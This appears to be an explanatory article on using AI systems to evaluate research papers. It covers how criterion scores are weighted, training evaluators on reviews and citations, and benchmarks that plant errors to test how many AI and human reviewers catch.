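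Li and colleagues also sorted every weakness in the human and AI reviews by topic and compared the shares. Clarity made up a smaller share of the weaknesses for nearly every model than for human reviewers, by 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 20 for GPT-5-mini. Reproducibility made up a larger share for several models, by 13 points for GPT-4.1-mini. An earlier analysis of more than 1,400 papers, by some of the same researchers, found that human reviewers prioritised novelty and clarity, while AI reviews emphasised empirical rigour.

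These shares are based on the number of comments, so they don't measure how much a complaint lowered the score. They also depend on how people sort the comments. For example, a missing citation could go under "adequacy of related work", which Li and colleagues count as clarity, or "positioning of novelty vs. prior work", which they count as novelty. Most of the 12 models were small or inexpensive versions, and larger ones may behave differently.

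A model's default may even be an improvement, since a reviewer that penalises awkward prose less could benefit authors who write in a second language. Still, an organiser should choose this leniency deliberately, and should check whether the model was disregarding clumsy sentences or failed to detect a confused argument.

### Turning several scores into one

*Commensuration* means combining scores on different criteria into one overall score. Suppose an AI reviewer gives two papers marks out of ten on each criterion. Paper A is careful but unoriginal, and paper B is original but less careful. The weights in the table are for rigour, novelty and clarity, in that order.

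| | Rigour | Novelty | Clarity | Overall with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Overall with weights 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 8 | 4 | 7 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Paper B | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

Changing the weights reverses the order, although the reviewer's opinion of each paper's rigour, novelty and clarity is the same in both columns. If the weight on clarity stays at 0.1, the papers tie at 6.3 when rigour is weighted 0.5 and novelty 0.4. An organiser who gives rigour slightly more weight than that ranks A first, perhaps without realising it.

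Human reviewers face the same problem, usually without stated weights. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has told reviewers of grant applications to weigh the criteria "as they see fit". Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, identifies this weighing as a source of bias. A reviewer may have unusual priorities, or may weigh the criteria differently for different applicants because of prejudice. Lee concentrates on the less obvious possibility that reviewers' weights, taken together, work against the goals of science even if every reviewer applies them impartially.

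Lee argues that journal reviewers and editors give too much weight to new and statistically significant effects. The share of published papers reporting a significant result ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. If studies that found nothing go unpublished, anyone who combines the published ones will overestimate the effect. In a survey of social science editors, 72% considered new effects more important than successful replications.

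Grant reviewers, by contrast, seem to give more weight to methods than to innovation. An analysis of 32,546 NIH applications from 2010 estimated how the overall score changed with each criterion score when the others stayed the same. A one-point change in the score for approach, which covers the methods, was associated with a 6.7-point change in the overall score, compared with 1.4 points for innovation. Lee notes that 6.7 is an awkward figure for a scale from 1 to 9. The analysis probably used the final scores, which run from 10 to 90 because NIH multiplies the average overall score by ten.

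These figures only approximate the reviewers' weights. A reviewer who already dislikes a proposal may mark down its approach to justify a poor overall score, which would make the analysis overstate the approach's influence. But a ratio of nearly five to one is hard to reconcile with an agency that says it wants creative discoveries. Journals and funders appear to err in opposite directions, so no single set of weights would correct both.

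It may be impossible to remove the bias entirely. *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Heesen, 2022) uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine many judgements into one, to argue that reviewers of grant proposals often cannot avoid it. Better weights also can't repair bias in the criterion scores. *NIH Peer Review* reports that criterion scores completely account for the racial disparities in overall scores, which suggests that those disparities arise before reviewers combine the criterion scores.

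### Learning the weights from a community

In 2013, AAAI's organisers tried to write down a rule that would favour "exciting but imperfect" papers over safe and solid ones. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6 on eight criteria, and were to recommend a strong accept for any paper with at least one 5 or 6 and no 1. Under this rule, a paper with a 5 for clarity and a 2 for everything else would earn a strong accept. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

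Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, use this story to argue for learning the rule from reviews instead. They assume that each reviewer has a private rule for turning criterion scores into an overall score, and that this rule is monotonic, meaning that a paper with equal or higher marks on every criterion never gets a lower overall score. They look for the one monotonic rule f that comes closest to all the reviewers' overall scores, then replace each of those scores with the one f produces from the same criterion scores.

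To say what "closest" means, they use a measure of error called the L(p,q) loss. For reviewer i and paper a, let x_ia be the criterion scores and y_ia the overall score:

loss(f) = { Σ_i [ Σ_a |y_ia − f(x_ia)|^p ]^(q/p) }^(1/q)

The inner sum adds up how far f is from one reviewer's scores across the papers that person reviewed. The outer sum combines these totals across reviewers. A higher p gives one large error on a paper more weight relative to several small ones, and a higher q does the same for the reviewers' totals.

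Suppose two reviewers each review one paper. One rule matches the first reviewer exactly and misses the second by 4 points, while another rule misses both by 2.5. With q set to 1, the losses are 4 and 5, so the first rule wins, which leaves one reviewer very unhappy. With q set to 2, the losses are 4 and about 3.5, so the second rule wins, which leaves both reviewers moderately unhappy.

No correct overall scores exist that could settle which setting is best. *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022), a later paper on the method, explains that Noothigattu and colleagues work around this by starting from properties that a fair procedure should have. They require three:

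- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the rule gives it that score too.
- Efficiency: if one paper's overall scores, put in order, are each at least as high as another's, the rule does not rank it lower.
- Strategyproofness: reviewers cannot bring the results closer to their own opinions by giving false overall scores.

They prove that the method has all three properties only if p and q are both 1. For the proof, they imagine that every reviewer reads every paper and that all the reviewers agree on the criterion scores. The rule then gives each paper the median of its overall scores, or the lower of the two middle scores if the number of scores is even.

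The median resists manipulation. For example, if three reviewers honestly score a paper 3, 5 and 7, the mean and the median are both 5. If the third reviewer reports 10 instead of 7, the mean rises to 6, closer to that reviewer's honest score, but the median stays at 5. Setting p and q to 2 would produce the mean, so it would reward the exaggeration.

The proof of this guarantee does not apply directly to a real conference, where each reviewer reads only a few papers and reviewers disagree about the criterion scores. Strategyproofness also covers only false overall scores. A reviewer who wants a paper rejected can still mark down its novelty, and the learned rule will turn that into a low overall score.

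Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews from the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Its selections overlapped by 79.2% with the papers the conference had accepted, so roughly one accepted paper in five would have changed. When NeurIPS used a second committee, about half changed. The conferences differ, but the comparison suggests that conflicting weights only partly explain why decisions vary. Noothigattu and colleagues call the change "arguably for the better", but we can't tell from the overlap alone whether the replacements were better papers.

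They present the method as a response to commensuration bias, but it addresses only part of what Lee describes. Learning the community's rule helps in the case they have in mind, where a few reviewers reject a novel paper that the wider community would have welcomed. Lee worries mainly that the community's own priorities are wrong. If reviewers give replications too little weight, a rule learned from them will apply that low weight more consistently. An organiser who shares Lee's worry has to set the weights deliberately, which raises the question of who has the right to choose them.

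A conference could also apply the learned rule to an AI reviewer's criterion scores. This assumes that a 7 for novelty means the same thing from a model as from a person, and the gaps that Li and colleagues found in overall scores give reason to doubt it. The organisers would need to compare the AI reviewer's criterion scores with those of human reviewers before using the rule.

### Floors, weighted sums and separate scores

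A weighted sum lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Suppose a third paper, C, scores 2 for rigour and 10 for both novelty and clarity. With the weights that favour novelty, its total is 7.6, which puts it above both A and B even if the 2 means that its experiments do not support its main claim.

A floor prevents this. If every paper needs at least 6 for rigour, B and C both fail, whatever the weights on the other criteria. A floor suits qualities without which the others lose their value, such as the validity of a central proof or the safety data in a drug trial. The online journals PLOS ONE and PeerJ go further and ask reviewers to judge technical soundness but not significance. In effect they have a floor and no ranking, so they can accept replications and null results. This works for a journal without page limits, but a conference with limited places still has to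 choose among the papers that pass.

Small scoring errors have large effects when the floor is a number. Paper B misses by one point, and reviewers often differ by more than that. A 6 from a generous model also means less than a 6 from a strict one, so changing the model would move the floor even if nobody intended it. It is safer to define the floor as a condition people can check, such as "no known error invalidates a main claim", and to have an expert confirm each failure. This also gives authors something specific to contest.

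A floor can also exclude work that should be funded. Lee cites a survey of 288 reviewers for an NIH programme that funds unusually creative research. The reviewers associated the most innovative projects with methodological risk, including unproven equipment or techniques. A strict floor on methods would therefore remove many of the proposals the programme is meant to fund. When a plan has no results yet, it makes more sense to ask whether the applicants could tell if their method failed.

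Weighted sums are better for ranking papers that have already passed the floor, when a committee is willing to trade one quality against another. A weighted sum gives a point the same value anywhere on the scale, so going from 4 to 5 for novelty counts as much as going from 8 to 9, although the second may separate a good paper from a landmark. A committee that values these gains differently can use a more flexible rule. The method of Noothigattu and colleagues allows this because a monotonic rule can contain steps and even a floor.

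Sometimes nobody needs an overall score. Authors who want to improve a draft learn more from separate scores and the reasons for them. Lee suggests that editors could use separate scores to build a varied collection, reserving some places for papers that excel at something reviewers usually undervalue. Paper B might get one of these places if its weaknesses are repairable. But when someone has to decide, separate scores only postpone commensuration. An area chair with 16 papers and little time may average the scores, which gives clarity as much weight as rigour.

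A conference could sensibly check first that each paper meets the minimum requirements, then have the AI reviewer mark each criterion separately, and weight the marks outside the model with a published formula. The model might still reach a verdict first and adjust its marks to fit, as people do. But the organisers could recalculate every overall score under different weights and look more closely at the papers for which the decision changes.

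## Training on past reviews, decisions and citations

Designers can also give an AI evaluator its values by example. They choose a record of past judgements, such as reviewers' scores, and train a model to predict it from the papers. The model then learns to reward whatever qualities led to good results in that record, including ones nobody would have put in a rubric.

This approach appeals to people who think reviewers know more than they can put into words. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) argues that much of the skill of judging ideas is tacit, and that publication records preserve it better than written instructions do.

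| Training target | Aim it stands for | When it arrives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of reviews | Useful feedback | About six weeks after the deadline at ICLR 2027 | Errors that no reviewer noticed |
| Reviewers' scores | The reviewers' own mix of rigour, novelty and significance | With the reviews | The weights behind the mix |
| Acceptance, or the rank of the journal | A venue's verdict on overall quality | Under three months at ICLR 2027, often longer at journals | How close the decision was, and how many places there were |
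| Citations | Significance | Two to five years in the studies below | Whether the result is correct |
| Replication results | Rigour | Years, if anyone repeats the study | Novelty, significance, and papers with no experiment to repeat |

Reviews and decisions are available quickly, but they come from reviewers and editors, so they contain the mistakes an organiser might hope to correct. Citations depend less on reviewers but take years to accumulate, so they describe an older field. A model trained in 2026 on five-year citation counts can use only papers from 2021 or earlier.

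### Learning to write like a reviewer

When developers fine-tune a model on past reviews, training raises the probability p that the model gives to each fragment the reviewer actually wrote:

loss = −Σ log p(next fragment | paper, review so far)

The sum has no term for importance. A sentence about a fatal error in a proof counts no more than an equally long and equally predictable sentence about typos, so a model can do fairly well by learning how reviews usually sound.

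OpenReviewer, which Idahl and Ahmadi released in 2024, is an early example of a model fine-tuned for reviewing. *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared it with newer general-purpose models on 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. OpenReviewer's ratings were closer to the human ones, with an average error of 0.86 points against 1.14 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But on average it raised only 19% of the weaknesses in the human review it matched best, while GPT-5.2 raised 42%. A larger share of OpenReviewer's criticisms matched a point made by a human reviewer (30% against 19% for GPT-5.2), which suggests that it keeps to a smaller set of common complaints.

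Its advantage on ratings is also less impressive than it looks. Scores of 5 and 6 made up 70% of the test set, partly because *Beyond Rating* excludes papers on which reviewers disagreed strongly. A program that answered 6 every time would miss individual reviewers' scores by about 0.97 points on average, which would probably beat GPT-5.2 on the rating measure.

### Learning from where papers were published

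Gong and colleagues used journals' decisions as the target. With help from experts in each field, they sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. From this pitch, the model learned to predict the tier of the journal that published the article. Training minimised −log p(correct tier), which is 1.39 when the model gives the correct tier a probability of 25% and 0.22 at 80%. Each field supplied roughly 2,100 to 5,600 examples.

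Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology) on articles it had not trained on. In management, the best model reached 59.2%, while 48 journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% on the same task.

This is strong evidence that the models can predict journal tiers, but weaker evidence that they have learned good judgement. They may have learned which topics and phrases journals in each tier favour. Gong and colleagues reply that surface cues can't explain the result, because the same models scored near chance before fine-tuning. But a model may need labelled examples to learn which cues go with which tier, and fine-tuning supplies those examples.

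Changing the wording is a better test. When the researchers cut the management pitches to short statements of the idea, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had relied heavily on the longer format. The larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

Neither version of the test assesses judgements of rigour, because the pitches contain no evidence to check. Standards also change over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent ones and predicted "exceptional" about 50% too often. The same model with newer examples scored 58.3%.

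### Testing untrained models against the same targets

Researchers also use scores and decisions to test general models not trained to review. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) reports that the best of five models had a correlation of about 0.15 with human scores. In the detailed results behind this number, the models saw only the title, abstract and keywords of 26,391 papers.

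Given the full text, nine models missed the human scores by 2.1 to 3.4 points on average. They were far too generous, with mean scores between 7.56 and 8.98 out of 10. The average error was 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people rated 3 or lower, but about 0.6 to 1.0 on papers rated 7 or higher. The smaller error need not reflect skill at recognising good papers, because a model that gives almost everything an 8 will be roughly right whenever people also give an 8.

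Some of this generosity is easy to remove. When Akella and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b how to use the scale and let it reason for longer, its average error on 339 papers fell from 1.88 to 1.13. They still found its scores bunched too closely together, and did not claim that it had become better at telling papers apart.

In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) tested decisions instead of scores. They prompted gpt-oss-120b to review 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions in several personas, including a theorist who stresses formal arguments and an empiricist who stresses experiments. A simulated author answered the reviews. The model then acted as an area chair, checking the reviewers' claims against the paper and recommending a decision. Its accept-or-reject recommendations matched the conference's decisions for 81.8% of the papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer.

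The human reviewers had a built-in advantage, because the conference used their scores to make the decisions. The 81.8% should also be compared with simpler methods. About 55% of the sample had been rejected or withdrawn, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 55%. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 63.7%. The AI reviewer clearly used more than word frequencies, but the classifier's result shows that vocabulary alone predicts some of what a conference accepts.

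Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three recent models score 100 oral presentations, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2026. They matched the papers by topic, which made it harder for a model to do well by recognising fashionable subjects. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, with medians of 6 and 4 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 8 and 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

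None of the models distinguished orals from posters, although human scores did. This is weak evidence about whether the models can recognise excellent work, because the human scores had helped to decide which papers became orals, and the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 rarely agreed on such honours. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez call the categories imperfect proxies, which also depend on how much room the conference has.

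These results look better than the 0.15 in *Pre-review to Peer review*, but the studies are hard to compare. The newer models read whole papers, and a third of the papers in their sample were orals, although orals made up under 2% of submissions. Including so many of the best papers makes it easier to separate good papers from bad ones.

### A reward built from citations

If reviewers often reject work that later proves important, a model trained to agree with them will do the same. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model in two stages. The first stage fine-tunes Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 20,000 reviews to teach it the usual form and rating scale. The second uses reinforcement learning with citations as the reward.

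In the second stage, the model writes four reviews of each paper, and a program extracts the overall rating r from each. If the paper later received c citations, the reward is:

target = min(10, c/5)

reward = 10 − 1.8 × |r − target| + bonus

The bonus is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7, and 0 otherwise. Training compares each review's reward with the average for the four reviews. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its first-stage version.

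For a paper with 20 citations, the target rating is 4, so a rating of 4 earns the full 10 points and a 7 earns 4.6. For a paper with 200 citations, the target is 10, so a 7 earns 8.6 (including the bonus) and a 6 earns 2.8.

The reward depends only on the review's rating, so a review with accurate criticisms and one with invented criticisms earn the same reward if they give the same rating. Rasool and colleagues suggest that editors can read the review to understand the rating, but the second stage of training does nothing to make the explanation true.

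The reward also ignores rigour. The formula would give a 2 to a correct theorem with 10 citations in a small field, and a 10 to a flawed paper with 60 citations, even if many of those citations come from people pointing out the flaw.

The main test used the 1,000 most-cited papers among those that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. ReviewGuard's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers. The human figure is hard to reconcile with the averages in the same paper, which suggest a much weaker relationship. Reviewers gave the most-cited tenth an average of 5.32 and the least-cited tenth 5.06, with no steady trend in between. Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers.

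ReviewGuard gave 10.2% of the high-impact papers a rating of 7 or more, compared with 1.8% for human reviewers. Part of this difference arises because ReviewGuard's ratings of the 1,000 papers were almost a full point higher on average. An editor would also need to know how many unremarkable submissions ReviewGuard rates 7 or more, and a test on papers chosen for their citations can't measure that.

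### Comparing pairs of papers

Raw citation counts favour large fields and older papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, reduced this problem by comparing papers from the same field and period. They built 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers in which one paper had considerably more citations than the other. Their model reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks one paper. Its reward is 1 if that paper has more citations and 0 if it doesn't.

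In the test, an answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order of the two papers was reversed. Training raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, too close to tell which model is better from a test of this size. Some of the smaller models gained much more from training.

A model could do well by recognising popular topics or the work of famous researchers. Tong and colleagues tested for this with pairs linked to the same computer scientist, and separately with pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the models had learned more than these cues.

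The 30-billion-weight model also improved from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which of two ICLR papers had the higher review score, although it was trained only on citations. It seems to have learned to recognize something that appeals to both reviewers and later readers. This might be the importance of the question or a clear and ambitious abstract. It can hardly be the quality of the evidence, because the model never sees the experiments.

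Gong and colleagues object to using citations as a target because citations take years to accumulate and depend on the prestige of the venue and the authors' connections. If a famous conference accepts a paper, more people read and cite it, so a model trained on citations partly learns which papers conferences accepted in the past. Comparing papers by the same researcher doesn't fully remove this effect, because one person can publish at both famous and obscure venues.

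Citations may also reward the wrong kind of importance. Akella and colleagues compared review scores with citations and with a disruption index, which is meant to measure how much a paper changed the direction of its field. The index is high when later papers cite a work without citing the work it built on. Scores from gpt-oss-120b predicted citations after five years slightly better than human scores did (a correlation of 0.21 against 0.14), but they were also more negatively correlated with disruption (−0.21 against −0.09).

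These correlations are all weak, and the model may have been trained on discussions of the papers, since they are old enough to have five years of citations. Still, if a model that wasn't trained on citations tends to give disruptive papers lower scores, a designer should check whether rewarding citations makes this worse.

### Noise, averaging and shared bias

One argument against imitation is that human reviewers are erratic and biased, so a perfect imitation of them would be too. Whether this is right depends on what the model imitates. Take the model of scores that Cortes and Lawrence used, ignore leniency, and split the shared view into merit and bias:

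score = merit of the paper + bias that reviewers share + one reviewer's own opinion

A model trained to predict a single score and minimize its squared error does best by predicting the average score that reviewers would give the paper. Nothing in the paper reveals which reviewers it will get, so their individual opinions largely cancel out, and the model would be more consistent than the people it learned from. By contrast, a model that writes reviews one token at a time learns the whole range of things reviewers might say and produces one of them at random, so much of the noise returns. Running it many times and averaging the scores would remove most of this noise.

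Noise in the target also limits how closely any model can match it. If the scores of two reviewers have a correlation of s, a model that knew exactly what reviewers have in common, and nothing about their individual opinions, would reach this correlation with the average of n reviewers:

maximum correlation = √( n × s / (1 + (n − 1) × s) )

Baumann and colleagues measured agreement of 0.18 between reviewers at ICLR 2026. At that level, the highest possible correlation is about 0.42 with one reviewer and 0.68 with the average of four. A modest correlation with a single reviewer is therefore reasonable, but 0.15 with an average of several reviewers is still poor.

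Averaging reviews doesn't remove the bias that reviewers share. Suppose reviewers' individual opinions typically move a score by 1.2 points, and all reviewers mark unfamiliar methods down by 1 point. Averaging four reviews shrinks the effect of individual opinions to about 0.6 points, and averaging 100 shrinks it to 0.12, but the penalty for unfamiliar methods stays at 1 point. More training data would only teach the model to apply this penalty more reliably.

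The human panels in *LLMs learn scientific taste* show that averaging judgments can achieve little. Junior researchers judging the management pitches picked the journal's tier 31.7% of the time individually. A majority vote of about 21 ratings per pitch, excluding ties, raised this to 40.8%. If the raters' errors had been independent and scattered around the journals' tiers, so many votes should have brought them much closer. The raters seem to share a view of these ideas that differs from the journals' view. Either the raters or the journals could be wrong, and the tiers can't show which because they reflect the journals' own judgments. The pitches also left out methods and results, which may explain some of the gap.

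Averaging several AI reviews also does less to remove errors if the reviews all come from the same model, because they tend to miss the same things. In *ReviewerToo*, a majority vote of all the personas matched 75.1% of the conference's decisions, slightly better than the 71.9% of the best single persona. But if the underlying model can't detect a kind of error, all the personas will usually miss it, however many vote.

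Designers need evidence from outside peer review to find a bias that reviewers share. Citations are only partly independent of peer review, since they depend on where reviewers allowed a paper to appear. Replications are better evidence, because a second team collects new data and checks whether the result holds. They still need careful reading, since researchers choose which studies to repeat, and an attempt can fail because the second team made a mistake or worked under different conditions.

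Replications are also far too rare to provide training data on the scale of 720,341 citation pairs. A small collection would be more useful as a test. Developers could give an evaluator trained on reviews a set of studies that other teams later repeated, and check whether it rates those that replicated higher for rigour. The model must not have seen the outcomes during training, so the replications would have to be recent or unpublished.

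## Rigour: finding errors and unsupported claims

Fine-tuning on past reviews did not make OpenReviewer good at finding errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 180 errors in recent machine-learning papers, and OpenReviewer found three of them. GPT-5.5, told only to write a referee report, found 64%. OpenReviewer is a small model, which may explain much of the gap, but it also learned from reviewers who miss most errors.

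### Five things to check

A paper can meet some standards of rigour but not others, so it helps to test an evaluator on each one separately.

| Part of rigour | Question with a checkable answer | How software can help | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Does each step follow from the last? | Computer algebra can test whether two expressions are equal | Whether the assumptions are reasonable |
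| Statistics | Could the data produce the reported figures? | A program can recalculate them | Whether the test suits the question |
| Code and data | Does the code produce the numbers in the tables? | A program can run it | Whether the data measure the right thing |
| Citations | Does the cited work support the sentence? | A model can retrieve and read it | Whether the cited work is reliable |
| Conclusions | Does a result support each claim? | A model can match claims to results | How far the finding applies elsewhere |

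Some error checks need no language model. The GRIM test, for example, checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 20 people give whole-number answers, the total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05 and can't be 3.47. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Brown and Heathers, who found inconsistent averages in about half of the psychology articles they tested. The test doesn't show whether an inconsistency comes from a typing mistake or invented data.

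### What human reviewers catch

In a 1998 experiment, Godlee and colleagues planted eight weaknesses of design and analysis in a manuscript and sent it to reviewers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that the reviewers found two on average. One in ten found four or more, and 16% found none. In later experiments, reviewers caught fewer than a third of planted major errors. Training helped only slightly, and the benefit did not last beyond six months.

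A journal may learn more than these averages suggest. Reviewers who have found two serious problems may stop looking, because those are enough to reject the paper. Most papers also have several reviewers. If four reviewers each had an independent 25% chance of finding a flaw, at least one would find it 68% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a flaw that one reviewer misses is often hard for the others to find too. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* describes methodological mistakes that recur in published papers because referees overlook them or don't take them seriously enough. Some journals have responded by adding methods experts to their panels.

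### How to build a test from planted errors

Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary paper contains, so it is hard to measure what share a checker finds. Planting errors solves this problem. In an early test from 2023, GPT-4 found the planted mistakes in 7 of 13 short computer science papers.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) automated the process. They had a language model map 257 papers from five AI conferences, linking each paper's main claims to the evidence, methods and settings behind them. A second model rewrote one passage to contradict the original. They repeated this at each distance from the main claims, using a fresh copy of the paper each time, and produced 1,164 contradictions. A third model acted as an *AI judge*, which rates reviews instead of papers. It compared the original passage, the altered passage and the review to decide whether the review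 had caught the contradiction.

One of the papers was about defending CLIP, an image-recognition model, against deliberately manipulated images. The original claimed that CLIP could defend itself with its own image encoder. In the altered copy, the same sentence was changed to claim that the encoder was not enough without retraining or outside models.

| Share of contradictions caught | In a main claim | One step away | Three steps away | Five steps away | All |
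|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system, four reviews | 73% | 47% | 27% | 15% | 41% |
| The same system, one review | 61% | 32% | 14% | 4% | 28% |
| LLM-Review with a newer model | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| LLM-Review as first designed | 15% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 6% |

The system that Teo and colleagues built reads the paper three times before it writes a review. When there were four reviews, an error counted as caught if any one review mentioned it. LLM-Review and two other older systems, including the AI Scientist's automated reviewer, caught about 6% of errors. Part of the new system's advantage comes from its underlying model. LLM-Review's rate rose to 16% when Teo and colleagues gave it the same model and let it read the whole paper.

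They take the falling detection rates as a sign that distance from a main claim is a good measure of severity. But some of the distant errors may be impossible to detect. In the CLIP paper, the contradiction three steps away changed experimental settings, such as a threshold from 0.2 to 0.5. Unless the paper gives the original settings elsewhere, no reader could know that the new ones are wrong.

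### What planted errors miss

Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. Human raters judged that 34% of 50 sampled planted contradictions did not flow naturally from the surrounding text, which could give them away. Teo and colleagues also tried their system on 211 papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv. It identified the stated reason for only 16% of the withdrawals, or 26% if similar problems counted. This test was harsh in some ways, because most of the papers were in mathematics and physics, and the authors' explanations could be vague. One explanation was only "a flaw in Lemma 9". The system's review included doubts about the proof of Lemma 9, but the AI judge did not count this as an exact match.

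Contradictions are only one kind of error. A study can use the wrong control group throughout and still be internally consistent. Omissions are even harder to detect, because there is no faulty sentence to notice.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. For example, none of the systems flagged it when Litvak removed the details of one study's preregistration and the statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

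Results also depend heavily on the model and its instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues planted another 177 errors in astrophysics papers. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60%, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. A much longer instruction that set out what to check raised Claude's share to 53% and Gemini's to 37%, but barely changed GPT-5.5's. A conference that changes the model or the prompt should therefore expect a detection rate different from the published one.

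### Google's tool and errors that authors admitted

Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones. Separate agents check each segment with access to the full paper. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to check for invented references or theorems.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the tool on part of SPOT, a benchmark of papers with errors that led to corrections or retractions. The test covered only errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science. The tool found 89.7% of them, compared with 55.2% for a single run of its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a paper on Banach spaces, the base model accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that undermined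 the main theorem.

The sample contained 29 errors in 26 papers, so the difference is between 26 errors and 16. Google's researchers also designed the grading, although one of them checked every grade. A bigger concern is that they do not say whether they switched off the tool's search during the test, because retraction notices are easy to find online. Teo and colleagues disabled search in their test on withdrawn papers for this reason.

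SPOT is also poorly suited to measuring false alarms. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which introduced SPOT, warns that its papers may contain unrecorded errors and recommends that a second expert check what a model flags. Jayaram and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, yet they suggest that arXiv could build such a system into its submission process. arXiv receives tens of thousands of submissions a month, so it would need to know how many sound papers the system would flag.

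The evidence from actual use comes from authors. About 4,500 papers submitted to ICML 2026 went through an earlier version of the tool, which ran on an older model, before the deadline. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports that in a survey with 869 responses, 35.4% of those with theoretical papers said the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, the figure was 11.6%.

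These numbers are encouraging for a tool that took about half an hour per paper, but nobody independently checked the gaps that the authors reported. The two accounts of the ICML survey also disagree on the share who found the feedback very or mostly helpful. The *Retrospective* gives 73.3%, while the later Google paper gives 90.7%, based on 733 responses.

### How many errors reach publication

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that peer review had missed. They ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 published papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). They used one copy of the model to look for objective mistakes, such as faulty formulas and tables that disagree with the text. They used a second copy to filter out false alarms and mark the mistakes that might affect results or mislead readers.

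The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Most were minor. For example, the number of optimisation steps in one robotics paper was 500 in the text but 1,000 in a table. But the checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. In an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control, one error in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

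To measure accuracy, the researchers examined 316 flags from 60 papers themselves and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60%. If these rates held everywhere, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.7 × 0.832 / 0.6). This estimate is rough because all 60 papers had at least one flag for a potentially substantive mistake, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

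The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices cannot fully explain the rise, because it also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages. Authors may have become more careless, or papers may now contain more mathematics per page.

### When most warnings are wrong

A checker can find most errors and still be wrong about most of the papers it flags. Suppose it flags 80% of seriously flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 papers.

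| | 20% of papers flawed | 5% of papers flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers | 200 | 50 |
| Flawed papers flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Sound papers wrongly flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 30% |
| Flawed papers among those not flagged | 40 of 760 | 10 of 865 |

The general formula, with *f* for the share of papers that are flawed, *d* for the detection rate and *a* for the share of sound papers flagged, is:

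share of flags that are right = f × d / (f × d + (1 − f) × a)

When flaws are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags much more than catching more flaws does. If 5% of papers are flawed, a checker that catches all of them but also flags 10% of sound papers is right in only 34% of its flags. A checker that catches 80% of flawed papers but flags only 2% of sound ones is right in 68%.

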